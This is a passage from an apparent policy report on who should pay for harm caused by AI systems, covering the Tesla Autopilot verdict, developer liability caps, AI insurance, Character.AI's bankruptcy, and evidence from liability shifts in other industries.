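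After learning about a cliff, participants moved across it in only 10 of 258 responses, nine times in the victim's favour. In a comparison group that learned only about rules without cliffs, 3 of 131 responses crossed the same points. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they raised the share of responses on the victim's side of the cliff by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

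Participants whose answers crossed the fault threshold rarely mentioned the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, but gave the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming that the company had assured the user the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the description.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless AI companies and users jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich defendant. Victims could then collect the users' share from the company when the users, who often have less money, can't pay it. The evidence on contributory negligence is weaker than the rest, because only 23% of the responses in that test started close enough to the cutoff to be informative. The proposal also doesn't help when the blame goes only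 to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 responses, because the victim's damages fall before anyone decides which defendant pays.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

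The jury valued the losses at about $129 million and put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla did not owe McGee's share because Florida generally uses several liability. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have sought the full $129 million from Tesla, leaving Tesla to pursue McGee, who could hardly have paid.

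The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit.

Several outside groups filed briefs for Tesla on 9 July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weak because a company can act recklessly and still contribute less to a crash than a driver who was not looking at the road. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw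 out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Judge Hand rejected a similar argument about tugboat radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, but a jury still has to decide whether a missing feature was worth its cost.

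Paying only a third of each loss would give Tesla too little reason to prevent crashes. With the punitive damages, it would pay nearly twice the victims' total loss. Even under the limit that the three states propose, it would pay about $170 million, more than the $129 million loss. The extra payment could make up for some of the crashes for which nobody sues, but punitive damages also make a company's costs depend heavily on whether a jury decides to punish it.

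### Liability caps and indemnities

Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of damages between a developer and a separate deployer largely to contract law, because both are usually corporations that can negotiate. A contract between them doesn't bind the victim, but it can determine who bears the cost afterwards.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud's standard terms for business customers limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. The terms also disclaimed any promise that the service would be free of errors.

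Suppose a clinic pays a developer $40,000 a year for a model that helps diagnose patients. The model makes a mistake, the clinic fails to catch it, and an injured patient wins $1 million. The jury divides the fault equally, but under joint and several liability the patient collects everything from the clinic. Ordinarily, the clinic could recover $500,000 from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees and a court applies the cap to claims for contribution, the clinic recovers only $40,000 and bears $960,000. If the cap also protects the clinic and the patient instead collects everything from the developer, the developer could bear the $960,000. Who bears most of the loss could therefore depend on which company the patient chose to pursue.

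An indemnity can override this. All three developers promised to defend business customers against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property, subject to exclusions. OpenAI and Google, for example, withheld protection for generated output if the customer had disabled or ignored the developer's safeguards. None of the three standard indemnities covered ordinary claims by people injured by a wrong answer.

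Some customers also indemnified developers. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to indemnify it for third-party claims related to the applications they built with its models. An integrator that accepted those terms might have had to reimburse OpenAI for a fault in the model itself, if the claim arose from the integrator's application. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would void such a promise made to a frontier developer.

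### Whether deployers can bargain for safety

A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, a right to see test results or a deadline for fixing faults. A hardware shop with a $200 monthly subscription will have to accept the standard terms or find another supplier. Switching helps only if another supplier offers better terms, and the three developers' caps were similar.

The copyright indemnities show that small customers can sometimes gain protection without negotiating. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced or expanded them within about four months in late 2023, while authors and artists were suing AI companies. Businesses were worried about the lawsuits, and a developer that refused to indemnify its customers risked losing them to one that did. The indemnities also gave developers a financial reason to stop their models from copying protected text.

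Personal injuries are harder to cover in a standard promise than copyright claims. Copyright risk depends largely on the model and its training data, but injury risk also depends on whether a customer uses the model to write advertisements or to calculate drug doses. A developer that charged everyone the same price would attract the riskiest customers.

Attaching conditions to the developer's promise to pay could reduce this problem. In Case B, the developer's fix and the deployers' human review were both worth their cost, but no fixed split of the damages led both sides to act. The developer could instead promise to pay all damages for any deployer that can prove it reviewed the outputs, while a deployer that skipped review pays for itself. Reviewing costs a deployer $2,000 and saves it at least $10,000 in expected damages. Once the deployers review, the developer is liable for all the remaining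 harm, so it spends $4 million on the fix to save $5 million. The total cost is then $11 million, the lowest possible. The promise works only if the deployer keeps good records and the developer has enough money to honour it.

### Insurance exclusions and new AI policies

Liability insurance can cover damages that the liable party can't pay. It can also weaken the incentive to take care, because a deployer whose insurer pays for every accident gains little by preventing one. The deployer has more reason to take care if its premium falls when it takes precautions or chooses a safer model.

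Insurers are better placed than most deployers to learn which models are safe. In Case A, a single deployer could learn almost nothing from its own record. An insurer covering all 1,000 deployers would expect about 20 claims of $1 million a year without the developer's fix and ten with it, a difference it could detect fairly quickly. If it cut the premium from $20,000 to $10,000 for customers using the fixed model, each would have a good reason to pay the developer an extra $5,500. They would not have that reason if the insurer charged everyone $15,000.

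This works badly when one fault can affect every customer at once. If there is a 2% chance each year of $1 billion in claims, the insurer will see no claims in most years and learn little about the model. It also needs enough capital to survive a year when the claims all arrive together.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion of claims arising from the use or development of AI, for several kinds of professional and management liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A hardware shop whose policy contained one could be uninsured if a customer was injured after its chatbot recommended mixing two cleaning products, although the same policy would probably have covered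 identical advice from a shop assistant. The lack of cover might persuade the shop to drop the chatbot, but a shop with few assets might keep it and be unable to compensate the customer.

Other companies began to sell the missing cover. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors and underperformance. The same year, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced a scheme that combines insurance with a safety standard and independent audits of AI agents.

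A company that fails an audit before cover begins may have to fix its system or go without insurance, so the audit is useful even if the premium never changes. But there is little public evidence that premiums closely follow safety. Insurers have few past claims to estimate the risk from, and an updated model may behave differently from the one they assessed. Premiums will probably depend first on broad facts, such as whether a system gives medical advice or can spend money, and only later on the quality of a developer's safety work.

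### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google settled Megan Garcia's lawsuit and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. Families who had not settled by autumn faced a much weaker defendant.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

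The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing reporting by 404 Media, puts the company's spending on computing at $10 million a month in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company in that position is close to judgment-proof, so the threat of damages gives it little incentive to improve safety.

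To save money, the company had also stopped developing its own foundation models and begun adapting open-weight models, which made it more of an integrator. A victim injured after the change might seek damages from the developer that published the weights, but that developer could argue that the company's own training had caused the harm.

Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models at an auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values its bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The cash from both deals comes to $44.7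 million, which is less than the debt reported at filing, and bankruptcy costs will reduce it. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

The company asked to sell its assets free of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction also required a court finding that the buyer had no liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale closed, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). If the court agrees, a family whose child was harmed before then cannot recover from the buyer. It will have to claim against what remains of the old company, where unsecured claimants usually share whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid.

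One reason to sell assets this way is that a buyer that had to take on an unknown number of lawsuits would offer less or not bid at all, leaving less for every creditor, including the families. The new owner will still be liable for harm it causes after the sale, so it has a reason to make the app safer.

Bankruptcy halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but usually not against its co-defendants, which makes a solvent supplier a more important target. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million and finds a bankrupt app company 80% at fault and its model supplier 20%. The app company's creditors receive 25 cents for each dollar they are owed. Under several liability, the supplier pays its $2 million share and the app company pays $2 million of its $8 million share, so the family recovers $4 million. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect all $10 million from the supplier.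 The supplier could then recover at most $2 million from the bankrupt company, and possibly nothing, because American bankruptcy law disallows a co-defendant's claim for contribution while it is still contingent.

A supplier exposed to that risk has a reason to require app companies to carry insurance before giving them access to a model. A bankrupt company's insurer generally still has to pay covered claims, up to the policy's limit. If the policy excludes generative AI, the family and the supplier face the same risk as if the app company had no insurance.

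## Evidence from other industries on where liability falls

The chemical and medical-device industries have long faced the question of whether a solvent company should pay for harm caused by a bankrupt partner. Court rulings, new laws and waves of lawsuits have shifted liability between linked parties in these industries, and economists have measured what happened next.

Most of their studies use a *difference-in-differences* design. They compare the change in places or products that a legal shift affected with the change over the same years in those it didn't affect. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. It works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the legal shift.

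### When a parent company stops being liable

The US Superfund law of 1980 makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay to clean it up. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt the subsidiary that caused the pollution. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent company counted as an operator. In some regions the parent was liable if it could control the subsidiary, in others only if it actually did, and in others only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected both tests based on control. A parent is now liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself.

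Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' plants in regions where the ruling reduced parents' liability with plants in regions that already had the narrow rule. They used emissions reports that plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. After the ruling, the affected plants put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground, and those with publicly traded parents put in about 17% more. Plants with no parent company did not pollute more, which makes a local cause such as a weak economy less likely.

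The plants did not produce noticeably more goods or employ noticeably more people. They made about 15% to 35% fewer changes to equipment and processes that prevent pollution, depending on the sample. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with weak credit scores. That fits the theory of judgment-proof firms, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The ruling also seems to have made subsidiaries financially weaker, since the share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point from an average of 4.3%.

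The percentages are approximate because plants report their own emissions and nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution. The study measures pounds of waste rather than illness. The law also varied only between eleven court regions, although the result held when Akey and Appel left out each region in turn.

For AI, the closest parallel is a wealthy developer that sells a risky product through a subsidiary with few assets. The parallel with an independent deployer is looser because a parent keeps its subsidiary's profits, appoints its directors and approves its spending, while a developer has no such authority over a deployer. A typical parent in the study also had about three plants to monitor, while the developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers. A parent may face a cleanup bill only after the plant has closed, when it can no longer prevent the pollution,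 but a developer that hosts its model may learn of a fault while it can still send every customer a corrected version.

The study also offers evidence on whether control tests discourage oversight. Where courts had asked whether a parent controlled its subsidiary in practice, the parent could reduce its liability by leaving the subsidiary alone. If the test had mainly discouraged oversight, abolishing it should have reduced pollution. Instead, pollution rose by about as much as in regions where the ability to control a subsidiary had been enough to make the parent liable. AI developers may respond differently, because a developer can keep its distance from a customer much more easily than an owner can stop overseeing its own business.

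### Moving dangerous work to smaller firms

A company can also avoid liability by having someone else do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a company time to arrange to avoid paying them. For example, it can hand the hazardous stage of production to a separate small firm, which may have no money or no longer exist when its workers fall ill.

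In a book chapter of the same title, Ringleb and Wiggins argue that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s encouraged companies to do this, and they link those changes to substantial shifts in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. This is weaker evidence about safety than the pollution study, because small firms enter an industry for many reasons and a count of firms doesn't show whether more workers were injured. A specialist might even do the work more safely than the large company had.

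More recent research shows a similar pattern inside corporate groups. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis of 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. Only 6% of the locations did pollution-intensive work, and the great majority of the most polluting sites were many corporate layers away from the parent. This is consistent with an attempt to avoid liability, but the groups might instead have bought companies that already owned those sites.

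The AI equivalent would be a large developer that leaves a risky use, such as companion chatbots for teenagers, to a start-up. Megan Garcia has alleged something similar about Google and the founders of Character Technologies, but her allegations are unproven.

The delay between exposure and harm protects an AI company less than it protected an asbestos manufacturer, because a chatbot can contribute to a death within months and its logs may record how. A start-up that deploys the chatbot is therefore more likely to still exist when the family sues, although it may be unable to pay. The comparison is closest when the start-up runs downloaded weights, because the developer then gives up control of the model, as a manufacturer does when it hands a process to another firm.

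### When each defendant pays for its own fault

These findings favour making a wealthy company answer for a poorer one, but evidence from American hospitals points to a drawback. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied births between 1989 and 2001, when 25 states changed their tort laws. Some states limited joint and several liability, so that a defendant could owe the whole award only if it bore at least half of the blame. Others capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering. Courts also struck down several reforms during the period.

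Currie and MacLeod took a 10% random sample of births in the states whose laws changed. They controlled for the mother's age, education and other characteristics, for differences between counties, and for separate trends in each state.

| Outcome | After limits on joint and several liability | After caps on damages |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | About 7% fewer | About 5% more |
| Complications that doctors can sometimes prevent | 13% fewer | 6% more |
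| Complications that doctors can't prevent | No effect | No effect |
| Newborns with low health scores | No effect | No effect |

These results suggest that the threat of liability restrained some doctors from performing unnecessary caesareans, and that caps on damages weakened this restraint. A caesarean paid roughly twice as much as a normal delivery, so some doctors had a financial reason to operate in borderline cases. The usual argument for caps is the opposite, that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to perform unnecessary operations.

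Currie and MacLeod explain the effect of joint and several liability with a simple model. In slightly simplified form, a doctor's expected liability is

H = λD + (1 − λ)S

where D is the expected cost of the doctor's own errors, S is the expected cost of errors by the hospital's staff, and λ measures how closely the doctor's liability follows the doctor's own conduct. Under joint and several liability, λ is below 1, because a wealthy hospital may pay for the doctor's mistake and the doctor may pay for a nurse's. Suppose a doctor could cut D from $10,000 to $5,000 by taking more care. If λ is 0.6, this reduces the doctor's liability by $3,000. If λ is 1, it reduces it by the full $5,000. Limiting joint and several liability raises λ and so rewards care.

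The model assumes that the reform raises λ, which the birth records can't confirm. Earlier theoretical work had found that joint and several liability could either strengthen or weaken the incentive to take care. The empirical pattern is better supported, because the reforms had no effect on problems such as breech birth, which a doctor can't prevent during delivery. The results for joint and several liability also held when Currie and MacLeod left out each large state in turn.

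The timing of doctors' responses provides another check. A new reform applied only to later births, and doctors did not change their behaviour before it took effect. But when a court struck down a reform, the old law also applied to births that had already happened. Doctors who expected such a ruling had a reason to adjust early, and there were some changes in the year before the ruling.

The evidence on damage caps is weaker. Their estimated effect on preventable complications became less certain when the sample excluded Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. States often adopted caps together with limits on joint and several liability, and the estimated effect of caps differed when Currie and MacLeod examined them on their own.

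A doctor, like a deployer, decides what to do in each case, and the hospital, like a developer, has more money. If the analogy holds, making the developer pay a deployer's share of the damages could make deployers less careful. That is a reason against the joint and several liability that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

The comparison with doctors fails because they feared lawsuits mainly for the time, the stress and the damage to their reputation. Their insurance usually covered the whole claim, and their premiums did not depend on their own records. But a national database lists every malpractice payment, and hospitals can search it. No similar database covers hardware shops whose chatbots give dangerous advice, and a shop without insurance or much money has little else to fear from a lawsuit.

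Doctors and hospital staff can also watch each other work more easily than a developer and a deployer can. A doctor's extra care helps one patient at a time, while a developer's fix can protect every deployer's users at once. A rule that weakened the developer's incentive to take care could therefore do more damage than one that weakened a single deployer's.

### When suppliers leave the market

Liability can also drive a supplier away. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients and their spouses then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40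 million.

In January 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers (letter reproduced in Galasso and Luo). It stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Other large suppliers did the same, and in one survey about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new implants by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, because lawsuits over those products might have reduced demand directly. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for high-risk implants fell by about half in their preferred estimate. American firms cut back more than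 foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. That suggests the shortage of materials was an important cause.

Their model shows why a supplier might leave the market instead of charging more. Suppose the highest prices buyers will pay for a unit of material are spread evenly from zero to $1, and the material costs nothing to make. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half the buyers purchase. If each sale carries 60 cents of expected liability, the best price is 80 cents and only a fifth of the buyers purchase. If expected liability exceeds $1 per sale, no buyer will pay enough to cover it. DuPont lost little by leaving because implants were a tiny part of its business, and the study found no fall in the company's own polymer patents.

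Some suppliers stayed and demanded indemnities and proof of insurance. For many others, negotiating separate contracts with small customers probably cost more than the sales were worth.

In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants from liability if the materials are not defective and the supplier takes no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years. The Act probably helped, but the recovery may also be partly due to implant makers, who had been looking for new suppliers and offering stronger indemnities.

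Patents measure invention rather than safety. Galasso and Luo value the missing implants at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure does not fully count the injuries patients avoided because some bad implants never reached them. The study therefore shows that liability can make a supplier leave, but it does not show that patients were worse off overall.

DuPont resembles a developer whose general-purpose model ends up in a risky product, with Vitek as the integrator and the surgeon as the deployer. A developer that earned little from mental-health chatbots could forbid that use, and careful integrators would lose access along with careless ones. Only a few companies supply the most capable models, so losing one supplier could matter a great deal. Integrators could still use downloaded weights, but the developer would not be monitoring that use.

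A similar exemption is harder to justify for AI developers. DuPont made a general-purpose material and lacked the expertise to judge each implant made from it. An AI developer can test how its model answers a suicidal user, and can correct a hosted model after release. Like the component-supplier rule, an exemption modelled on the 1998 Act would reward the developer for staying out of its customers' testing, and courts would still have to decide whether the model was defective.

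Shifting liability towards a supplier can also backfire when the supplier charges the same price everywhere. Galasso and Luo cite an argument by Helland and colleagues (2018) that a small state can increase sales of a harmful product by making its national producer more liable. If a small state shifts liability from doctors to a drug company, doctors have less reason to hesitate before prescribing the drug, while its national price barely changes. The same could happen if one state shifted all liability from deployers to a developer that charges the same subscription price everywhere.

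### Lawsuits against the maker of a product

The best evidence on whether lawsuits make later products safer concerns manufacturers rather than their suppliers. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending major litigation, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in the same category. Other companies in that category also became less likely to apply, but by a smaller amount. The decline ended soon after the litigation did, and it did not spread to other kinds of device.

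In the study, companies introduced fewer new products for several years, but the devices they introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by the content of patents. Part of this drop in new products may come from legal advice to postpone safety improvements while a case is pending, because in some states a victim's lawyer can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective.

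Device makers correspond to AI developers and hospitals to deployers, but the study does not test what happens when liability moves from one to the other. AI products also change much faster than medical devices. Many versions of a model would come and go during seven years of litigation, and a developer that postponed updates for that long would lose its customers. It might still avoid describing an update as a fix for a known danger, which would make it harder for deployers to know what had been wrong.

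Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected some reports of medical device problems in a system closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that public information about such problems significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. If the same holds for AI, the effect of any liability rule will depend partly on whether victims and their lawyers can learn about earlier incidents.

### Changes at AI companies after lawsuits

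Some AI companies have changed their products after being sued. In October 2024, the month Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced new protections for users under 18 and a notice for anyone who had chatted for an hour. A year later, it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Matthew and Maria Raine sued over their son's death.

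The timing and content of these changes are consistent with liability improving safety, since the changes address the kinds of harm that the families described. But the companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that covered both companies, and California passed a law on such chatbots the following month. Newspapers were also reporting the deaths widely. When Character Technologies announced the end of open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Either company might also have been planning some of the changes before anyone sued.

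The link between a lawsuit and a company's conduct is clearer when a court orders a change. The Munich court's order requires Google to change its AI Overviews only where they repeat particular false claims about two publishers. Google could comply by blocking a few summaries, without making the model less likely to mix up other companies.

No study yet seems to show that a lawsuit or liability rule caused an AI company to improve its safety measures. The studies of pollution and childbirth compared plants and doctors in places with different laws, which would be hard to do with developers. A developer usually offers the same hosted model across the country, so a California law that made the developer more careful would also make the model safer in Texas, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Deployers would be easier to study. If one state made hospitals liable for their AI systems'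 errors and a neighbouring state did not, researchers could compare how often doctors in each state checked the same model's answers and how many patients were harmed.
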